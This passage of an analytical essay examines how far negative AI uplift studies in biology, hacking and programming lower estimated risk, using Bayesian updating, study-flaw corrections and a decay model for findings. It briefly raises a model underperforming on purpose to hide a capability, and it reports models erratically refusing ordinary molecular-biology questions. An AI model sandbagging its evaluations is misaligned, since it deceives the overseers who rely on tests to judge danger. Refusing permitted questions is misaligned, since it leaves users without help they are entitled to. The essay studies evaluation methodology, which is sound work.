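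The trial also cast doubt on the written biology tests behind much of the earlier worry, which is a reason to lower the probability of danger more. In METR's account of the trial, a co-author treats the result as informative about other threats because models' scores on tests in different fields tend to rise together. If the written tests overstated the danger from novices, they may have overstated other dangers too. The co-author still counts the trial as one source of evidence among several, and describes the change in people's risk estimates as "somewhat downwards".

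The forecasters' other answers are also consistent with reasoning in steps. Parry and colleagues report that forecasts of whether novices could carry out a full procedure for making a live virus fell notably more than forecasts of an outbreak, as they should have, because the trial bears more closely on the first question. Similarly, forecasters only roughly doubled their estimate of outbreak risk when asked to suppose that the success rate with AI was five times as high. In the institute's earlier survey, the median expert thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the yearly risk would be 1.25%, but only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On that view, most of the extra danger depends on safeguards and screening, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

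Some of the forecasters' other estimates fit the averaging rule less well. They put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if a repeat trial found a 5% success rate, and at 0.7% if AI raised the rate to 25%. Their overall estimate before the 2025 results was also 0.3%, even though the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Someone who expects a high success rate, and thinks it would mean more danger, should already hold the higher estimate. The comparison is rough, since the medians may come from different people and the repeat trial concerned newer models. But the forecasters may have changed their estimate so little partly because they had never fully counted the uplift they expected, and so had less to subtract when it failed to appear.

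A fall of a third seems about right for the group as a whole, but it could be far too small or too large for an individual. Someone who thought most of the 2028 risk came from novices with AI models should have cut their forecast sharply. Someone worried mainly about state programmes and laboratory accidents could reasonably have left their forecast unchanged, as 30 people did.

### Do believers in a risk explain away every negative result?

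These allowances for low power and other steps may look like excuses. If a positive trial would have caused alarm but a negative one is dismissed, critics can fairly ask what result would count against the risk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They are writing about human extinction through AI, but the complaint applies equally to biosecurity.

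The pattern they object to is real and old. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky himself recalls Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only half of this argument, but Spee saw many trials, so the fault became obvious to him.

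Critics can use the averaging rule to test anyone worried about AI and biology by asking, before the result, how likely a positive result is and how worried it would make them. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 30%, would raise it to 76% after a positive result, and gives that result a 14% chance must lower it to 22% after a negative one. Staying at 30% would be an arithmetic mistake, however good the reasons sound. Critics would also be wrong to call a fall to only 22% evasive, since it follows from the earlier answers.

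Forecasts recorded before a trial make it much harder to explain away a negative result. The novices may have been too inexperienced with AI for the study to find anything, but anyone who believed this beforehand should have predicted a negative result. The median forecaster predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. People who made predictions like that can still argue that the trial missed something, but they can't claim that they expected this in advance.

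Another common reply is that novices were never the main worry and that experts with AI models are more dangerous. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance that models help novices, a 10% chance that they help only experts, and a 70% chance that they help neither. A trial of novices with 90% power then comes out negative. The chance that models help novices falls to about 3%, while the chance that they help only experts rises from 10% to 12%, because a negative result is expected if only experts benefit. It is therefore reasonable to pay relatively more attention to experts. But the total chance of dangerous help has dropped from 30% to 15%, so someone who switches to talking about experts and stays just as worried overall is evading the result. If help for novices and help for experts tend to go together, as METR's co-author suspects, the chance for experts may fall as well.

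Nearly three times as many forecasters lowered their estimate as raised it, so the survey doesn't support the claim that believers explain away every negative result. The nine who raised it may have had good reasons. Any who had expected almost no novices to succeed without AI learned that about one in fifteen could, which is a reason to worry more about novices in general. Others may have reacted to news from the three months between the surveys. The 30 who didn't change their estimate are harder to judge, because some may have always thought the risk lay elsewhere and others may have decided that no trial would change their mind.

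The same standard applies to sceptics of the risk. The research group Epoch AI argued that written tests failed to address the sceptics' main point, the physical difficulty of laboratory work, and that answering it would probably take studies of people doing that work. The Active Site trial was such a study, and its main result supported the sceptics, so people who had been more worried should move somewhat towards their view. But a sceptic who would have dismissed a positive result because a tidy laboratory with free supplies is nothing like a real attack can't use the negative result as evidence of safety, since the same objection applies to it.

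Negative results also become harder to dismiss as weak when they are repeated. A single negative trial with 36% power lowers a person's probability of danger only from 30% to 22%. Five independent trials of the same models, each with the same power and all negative, would lower it from 30% to about 6%.

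## Why can a study miss a capability that exists?

Repeating a trial makes a negative result more convincing only if the trials don't all share the same fault. If five trials gave novices the same inadequate training, all five could come out negative even with thousands of participants. Statistical power calculations don't account for the chance that a study's design can't reveal the effect at all.

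A study can miss a capability if testers fail to elicit the model's full ability, recruit the wrong users, set an unrealistic task, use a model that refuses to answer, or choose a poor measure of the harm. A model might also underperform on purpose, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. The Active Site trial is a good place to look for such faults because other researchers have since reviewed its participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

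### What went wrong in the DNA assembly task

DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. Participants had to build two plasmids (small rings of DNA) from a stock of 17 pieces. They had to work out which pieces to join and how, which can be done at a computer, and then join them in the lab.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 made both plasmids. It looked as though the other 44 knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

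In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a reanalysis that changes this account. Many participants had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, so the researchers used the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people had joined in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method.

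| AI group, DNA assembly | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |

The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

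The 41% probably overstates how well novices would do at the bench with good advice. People who found a workable plan despite the models' errors may have been more skilled than the rest. The coding was also based on each person's last attempt, so someone who started with the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

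Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate of how much the wrong advice reduced success. If all 60 had had a workable plan and had succeeded as often as the 29 did, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have made both plasmids, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is generous, but it suggests the same novices with better models might have benefited substantially on the task where the trial found no benefit.

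### Why the cause matters more than the result

Before the reanalysis appeared, people drew opposite lessons from the trial. Some thought it confirmed the importance of *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. Both explanations fit the same P value, but they imply very different things about the next few years.

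If the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, a model with better answers would change little. The finding would remain a fair guide until novices got more practice, or until hired staff or robots did the manual work. If they failed because of wrong advice, a new model could remove the obstacle within months. A funder planning research for 2028 needs to know which explanation is right, but a result of "no significant difference" doesn't distinguish between them.

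The reanalysis suggests that both planning and bench work were obstacles. In the AI group, 17 people never requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not work, 17 had a workable plan but still failed, and 12 succeeded. Bad planning stopped more people than bad bench work did, at least on this task.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 as a sign that basic laboratory competence is common. Most of those graduates had teachers, so they are only loosely comparable to a lone novice. But the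 trial gives the argument some support, since 55% of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks without AI or a teacher.

The mid-2025 models gave wrong advice on DNA assembly, and the trial measured that correctly. The result misleads people only if they read it as evidence about novices' manual skill, or about models that no longer make those errors. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

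Knowing the cause of a negative result also shows what to monitor. Choosing DNA pieces needs no laboratory, so testers can cheaply test every new model on that step. If models start to get it right, one of the main reasons for the 2025 result will no longer apply. If bench skill had been the only obstacle, monitoring automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire would have made more sense.

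### Tasks and scores that don't track the harm

A computer-based study with models of about the same generation found a very large benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each usually did one task, either with or without AI.

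Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

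The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested answers on a screen, while the Active Site trial tested whether cells lived and viruses formed. An attacker needs both kinds of work, so a negative result on one doesn't cancel a positive result on the other. A reader who saw only the bench trial would underestimate how much the models of 2025 could tell a beginner. The computer study measured this, but a reader who relied on it alone would overestimate what the beginner could do with the information.

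A small choice in task design can also hide a benefit. On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the key method. They suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right literature, where AI would have helped most. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the participants' instructions also accidentally lacked a required section.

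The Active Site trial had restrictions that no attacker would face. Participants could not study the tasks at home, post questions on forums or message anyone for help, and the AI group could use the models only during sessions. Active Site says it deliberately made conditions hard for novices. Lifting the restrictions would have helped both groups, so the effect on the measured uplift is unclear. The gap between the groups might have widened with more hours on a model, or closed if participants could get advice from a biologist on a forum.

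Scoring can also cause a study to miss a capability. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests) describes an automated virology test on which Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81, but Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned points, and doesn't think the new model is less capable.

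Another Anthropic test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 passed for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic now plans to drop the test, because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not. A score on such a test, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

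### Weak elicitation

A study can miss a capability that a model already has if the model needs better tools or methods to show it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

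Human users can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 61% alone, while novices with AI scored 42%. Novices with AI clearly did better than every model alone on only one question set, and some participants had found that set's questions online.

A trial with people measures the model's ability and the users' skill together, as METR points out in its account of the Active Site trial. Whether that is a fault depends on what a funder wants to know. Beginners with four hours of training are the right participants for finding out what an ordinary beginner could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but they are a poor guide to what the most persistent users could do, or to what beginners will do once everyone has had years of practice.

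Training users takes more than telling them to trust the model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the DNA assembly task, however, deferring meant joining the wrong pieces. Experience also seems to have lowered the AI group's opinion of the models in the Active Site trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

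Companies' own tests have the same weakness. MCNAIR, which reviewed the system card for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's negative conclusion about novel weapons depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming with people. For Mythos 5, Anthropic expected better prompting and software to fix some of the failures its testers saw, including inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. A conclusion based on those failures could become false without a new model.

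### Models that refuse

A refusal shows only that the model would not answer, but in a table of scores it looks like a failure. Refusals can also be erratic. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a technique for analysing clinical samples. Every other model tested answered it, including an earlier Claude and several models whose parameters anyone can download. The author also recalls an Opus model refusing basic questions about DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

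Testers can reduce refusals by using a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The Active Site trial did this, so refusals probably explain little of its result. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for the tests most prone to refusals, although even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models without human users on the long virology problem, so those scores may understate the models' capability. The safeguards hardly hindered the study's human participants, as 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

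Refusals should count in a model's favour when a study tests whether the public can get dangerous help from a product, but not when it tests what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets round its safeguards. A study can therefore be right that the product doesn't give the public dangerous help, but wrong to conclude that the model lacks the capability.

### Should studies test novices or experts?

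A trial can miss a real capability because its participants can't use it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that this may be why trained scientists have reported much better results with AI. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in tests of Mythos 5.1, where users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often and those who didn't know how carried them forward.

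Some biosecurity researchers conclude that trials should concentrate on experts. They expect AI to make experts dangerous first, because an expert who is stuck on one or two steps needs much less help than a beginner. A trial of novices would then reveal the danger too late. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

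People usually reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 people among the roughly 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. Novices who would kill would then outnumber such experts by 1,500 to 1, so help for an expert would have to raise the chance of success 1,500 times as much as help for a novice to add the same danger.

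This argument is stronger than it looks because no feasible trial could settle it. If AI raised an expert's chance of success by 50 percentage points, a rise of one thirtieth of a point for novices, or one extra success in 3,000 people, would add just as much danger. The Active Site trial could not have detected an effect that small, so its negative result doesn't show that experts are the greater worry.

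However, the calculation treats everyone as equally likely to try and equally able to get access to a laboratory, and most of the 300 million would never have that access. Righetti's model gives more weight to training, and in it biologists with doctorates account for much of today's risk.

The evidence on experts is thin, and none of it comes from a large laboratory trial. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, and their procedures were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. None of them produced a complete procedure, and Anthropic had said in advance that only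 an average below 1.8 would be notable.

The experts did benefit, but not enough to reach the threshold. The groups were also too small to rank similar models. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, while an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

Other results suggest that AI narrows the gap between specialists and everyone else. In an exercise with Mythos 5, pairs of biologists and AI experts planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team used AI, so the exercises didn't measure the gap without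 it.

Much of the dispute is about what a trial is for. Experts are better participants for an early warning, while novices and people with some training matter more for estimating the total risk. In cybersecurity, so little was known about attackers below expert level that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). In biology, the obvious gap is trials of experts doing laboratory work. METR argues that pilots should begin now, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

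### Adding the chance of a flawed study to the calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general way to allow for faults like these. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let *C* be the catastrophe and *S* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + \big[1 - P(S)\big]\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

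One example is a report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

The same reasoning applies to a negative finding. Take a study with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and suppose there is a 20% chance that its design could not have revealed the capability. A study with such a flaw comes out negative 95% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a negative result if the danger is real is therefore

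$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.27$$

instead of 0.10. If there is no danger, the chance is still 0.95. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.105 to 0.28, and a funder who started at a 30% probability of danger should end at about 11%, not 4%.

Averaging the two cases, with 80% weight on 4% and 20% on the original 30%, gives a little over 9%. This is slightly too low, because a negative result raises the chance that the study is flawed from 20% to about 25%. With that correction, Ord and colleagues' formula also gives 11%.

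The table shows where a funder who starts at 30% should end after one negative result.

| Chance that the design could not reveal the danger | 36% power | 90% power | Perfect power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| 5% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% | 19% | 18% |

Possible flaws matter much more for a strong study than for a weak one, which would not change the estimate much anyway. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw, even a study of unlimited size cannot lower the funder's estimate below 8%. In the Active Site trial, the exact counts alone would lower the probability that AI triples novices' odds of success from 30% to 7%. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the probability would fall only to 12%.

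The 20% is a judgement, not a measurement. Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers have a serious flaw, which they treat as a lower bound. The chance that a trial's users, task or elicitation fail to match a real threat must be much higher, since a study can be free of errors and still test the wrong thing. Anything from 10% to 40% seems defensible for a single trial of novices.

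The estimated chance that a study is flawed is easy to adjust, so people could use it to explain away unwelcome results. Stating the estimate before the trial and accepting its implications guards against this. For example, a funder who allows a 20% chance of a flaw must also lower the expected chance of a positive result from 31% to 25%.

The correction also shows that a different kind of trial would help more than a repeat of the first. Of the remaining 11%, nearly 8 percentage points come from the possibility that the design could not reveal the danger, and only about 3 from bad luck. A second negative result from the same design, with the same possible flaw, would lower the estimate only from 11% to 8%. Ord and colleagues note that an independent argument reduces the doubt much further. A second negative trial of equal power whose possible flaws were unrelated to the first's, perhaps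 with practised users and a different task, would lower the estimate to about 3%.

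## How long does a negative finding stay true?

All the estimates so far concern the models tested in a study. Developers replace those models within months, so anyone who relies on a negative finding soon has to apply it to untested models. The Active Site result will always describe what the models of mid-2025 did for 153 novices, but each new release makes it weaker evidence about what a novice can do today.

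How long a negative finding stays true depends on the capability. In hacking, one model's complete failure on a test did not predict how the next major version would do. In biology, two negative studies came out in January 2024, and the leading companies began treating new models as possibly dangerous 16 to 18 months later. Some negative findings have lasted longer.

### A simple decay model

Suppose a study leaves a funder 95% sure that no available model has a feared capability. Suppose also that, if the capability is absent, there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within a year, and that it is no more likely to arrive in one month than in another. The probability that it is still absent after *t* years is then

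$$P(\text{absent after } t) = p_0 \times (1 - a)^t$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that it is absent today and *a* is the chance that it arrives within a year. After six months this gives 0.95 × 0.5^0.5, or about 67%. After a year it is slightly less than half.

| Chance of arrival within a year | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 85% | 76% | 61% |
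| 50% | 80% | 67% | 48% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 42% | 19% | 4% |

The arrival rate soon matters more than the quality of the study. At an annual rate of 50%, even a perfect study that made the funder certain the capability was absent would leave them only 71% sure after six months, compared with 67% for the study that left some doubt.

The formula is too simple. New abilities come with new models and tools, so the probability that a finding still holds should fall in steps. If nothing new launches, a finding may be as reliable four months after the test as on the day itself, but it may be out of date the day after a launch. The formula also treats a capability as either present or absent, although most trials measure how much a model helps.

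It also assumes that a capability reaches everyone at once. An attacker who needs a model they can download and modify has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. UK AISI found that in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

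### What evidence could set the arrival rate?

The reason a study came out negative is the most useful evidence of how long its finding will stay true. In DNA assembly, bad advice from models held novices back. That problem can disappear with the next release, so a negative finding caused by bad advice is likely to stop being true sooner than one caused by a lack of manual skill.

Measured trends can also help estimate how long a negative finding will stay true. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If an attack would take an expert eight times as long as the longest task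 models can now complete reliably, models need three more doublings to carry it out. That would take two years at the old rate and 14 months at the new one, so three months of extra data would have brought the expected date forward by ten months.

Partial success is another warning sign. The Last Ones, a test network from UK AISI, requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have grouped Opus 4.6 with a model that could not complete the first step.

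Forecasts can also help estimate how long a finding will stay true, but most recent ones have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

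The people who forecast the Active Site trial made the opposite mistake by expecting too much of AI. Superforecasters came closest in that survey, although they did worst in Todd's scoring. Both records make sense if people underestimate how fast models improve but overestimate how much a better model helps a beginner in the lab. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to assume a higher arrival rate for hacking, which a model can do alone, but a weaker one for laboratory work.

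### Biology: two negative studies and what followed

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) reports an experiment with models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Specialists then rated how workable each plan was, from 1 to 9.

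Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (P = 0.64). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The average plan scored between 3 and 4, and a satisfactory plan needed at least 7, so this was fairly good evidence that these models could not make such teams' plans workable. But one of the models refused many detailed questions, so the study is weaker evidence about what that model could have done without safeguards.

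Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities as assistants, but said they had not measured how far beyond. A reader in 2024 therefore could not tell from the study whether the next generation of models would fall just as short.

The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet for five written tasks, while the other half could use only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect any but very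 large effects.

OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift", but also thought the unrestricted model might help experts find information about biological threats. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was conclusive. That was correct for 2024's models, and there was even more reason to be cautious about later ones.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers that block dangerous answers about weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 did either, but it applied them because its policy was to do so unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold, and because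 it wanted to test and improve them before they became essential.

OpenAI followed within two months. On 18 June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) stated that o3 was still below the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat. It added that upcoming models would probably reach that level, and that waiting for an actual biological threat before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High.

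OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold for that level. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), earlier models had already been close, and several improvements that each looked minor could together be enough to cross it. OpenAI gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High.

By these dates, both companies had lost confidence that they could show their newest models to be safe. That takes less evidence than showing that a model is dangerous, so the dates don't mark when the capability arrived. Neither company had found that the 2024 studies were wrong. The Active Site trial, which tested leading models from both companies that same summer, found no detectable effect on its main outcome. The safeguards therefore came before clear evidence of danger, as the companies intended.

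The case for danger has strengthened since. In December 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title nearly reverses RAND's earlier conclusion. The paper relied on historical cases and did not repeat the 2024 experiment, so it is not a failed replication. A later RAND study, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. If Anthropic's August 2026 warning about Fable 5 is right, the reassuring conclusion of 2024 was out of date within three years of the release of the models it covered.

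### Hacking: a failure that did not last one generation

In July 2025 OpenAI tested whether its models could break into a simulated network modelled on a small online shop. ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed, even with a rough plan from the testers, and succeeded only when given part of the solution code. OpenAI reported that none of them got very far unaided, so there was little partial progress to suggest that Mythos Preview would finish The Last Ones nine months later.

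AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's December 2026 report on the tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that was 12 out of 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

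AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result doesn't show that the Astra models could break into a well-defended company. But anyone who had concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that networks like this would be safe from AI for another year would have been wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra appeared.

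Other tests make the jump look less sudden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore already do some of this work, which its zero on Zero Energy did not show. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite", so that negative finding held for both generations. Given the jump on Zero Energy, it would be unwise to count on it holding for the next.

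Before the AISI result and GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

### Software: AI that slowed programmers down

A well-known negative finding from 2025 concerned AI's usefulness to programmers. It matters for safety because AI that speeds up programming could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

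METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

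The 2025 finding of a slowdown was therefore probably out of date within a year, but METR considers its new data only very weak evidence of how much had changed. The second study also shows that a finding can become harder to check as it becomes less accurate. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which shrinks the comparison group that researchers need.

### A negative conclusion that has held

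The best counterexample is the negative finding on designing new biological weapons, as opposed to copying known ones. In July 2025, outside experts tested whether ChatGPT agent without its safeguards could help with such a design. They found that it could summarise published research well, but OpenAI reported that it gave no significant help in designing something new, workable and dangerous. Anthropic still reached a negative conclusion about new biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to a model from June 2026. The conclusion has held at two companies and across several generations of models.

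The evidence for this stability is weaker than a repeated trial would provide. The companies used different tests, and Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming, which better prompting might fix. The stability could also reflect a high threshold, because a model can get much better at helping biologists and still be unable to invent a weapon.

Even so, a conclusion that survives several real tests deserves more trust than the simple formula implies. Suppose a funder is unsure whether the chance that the capability arrives within a year is 20% or 80%, and thinks both equally likely. The overall chance for the first year is 50%. If a reliable test after a year finds the capability still absent, the lower rate becomes four times as probable as the higher one, and the chance of arrival in the second year falls to 32%. A year without testing would not justify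 this lower estimate.

### How often should researchers retest?

A funder can decide when to retest by choosing how low the probability that the capability is still absent may fall. If that probability starts at 95%, it falls to 80% after about nine months when the chance of the capability arriving within a year is 20%, after three months when the chance is 50%, and after between five and six weeks when it is 80%.

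In the account of the Active Site trial that METR published, Luca Righetti proposes running randomised trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still run cheaper benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. By the 80% standard, a six-month interval is short enough only if the chance of the capability arriving within a year is below about 29%. A chance that low might be reasonable for manual laboratory work, but the hacking results suggest a much higher rate.

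Publication delays lengthen the interval in practice. The Active Site sessions took place in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. With a 50% arrival rate, if trials ran every six months and each took six months to publish, a funder would be 67% sure on publication day that the capability was still absent, and 48% sure just before the next result. Publishing within a month would raise those figures to 90% and 63% without extra trials. Faster analysis may therefore be a cheaper improvement than more frequent trials.

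Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This would suit a capability that develops in steps, because researchers could start testing a new model soon after its launch without waiting for a scheduled date.

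Benchmarks can fill the gap between trials only while models still find them hard. The biology benchmark LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, while human experts scored 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Once models match experts, the test can no longer show that they are safe. Testers would learn more from narrow checks on whatever stopped people in the last trial. If a new model passed one of these checks, a full trial would become more urgent.

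Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a trial finds danger after launch, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The company can't do this once it has released a model's weights, so a trial six months later would come too late.

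## When does a lower risk justify a smaller research budget?

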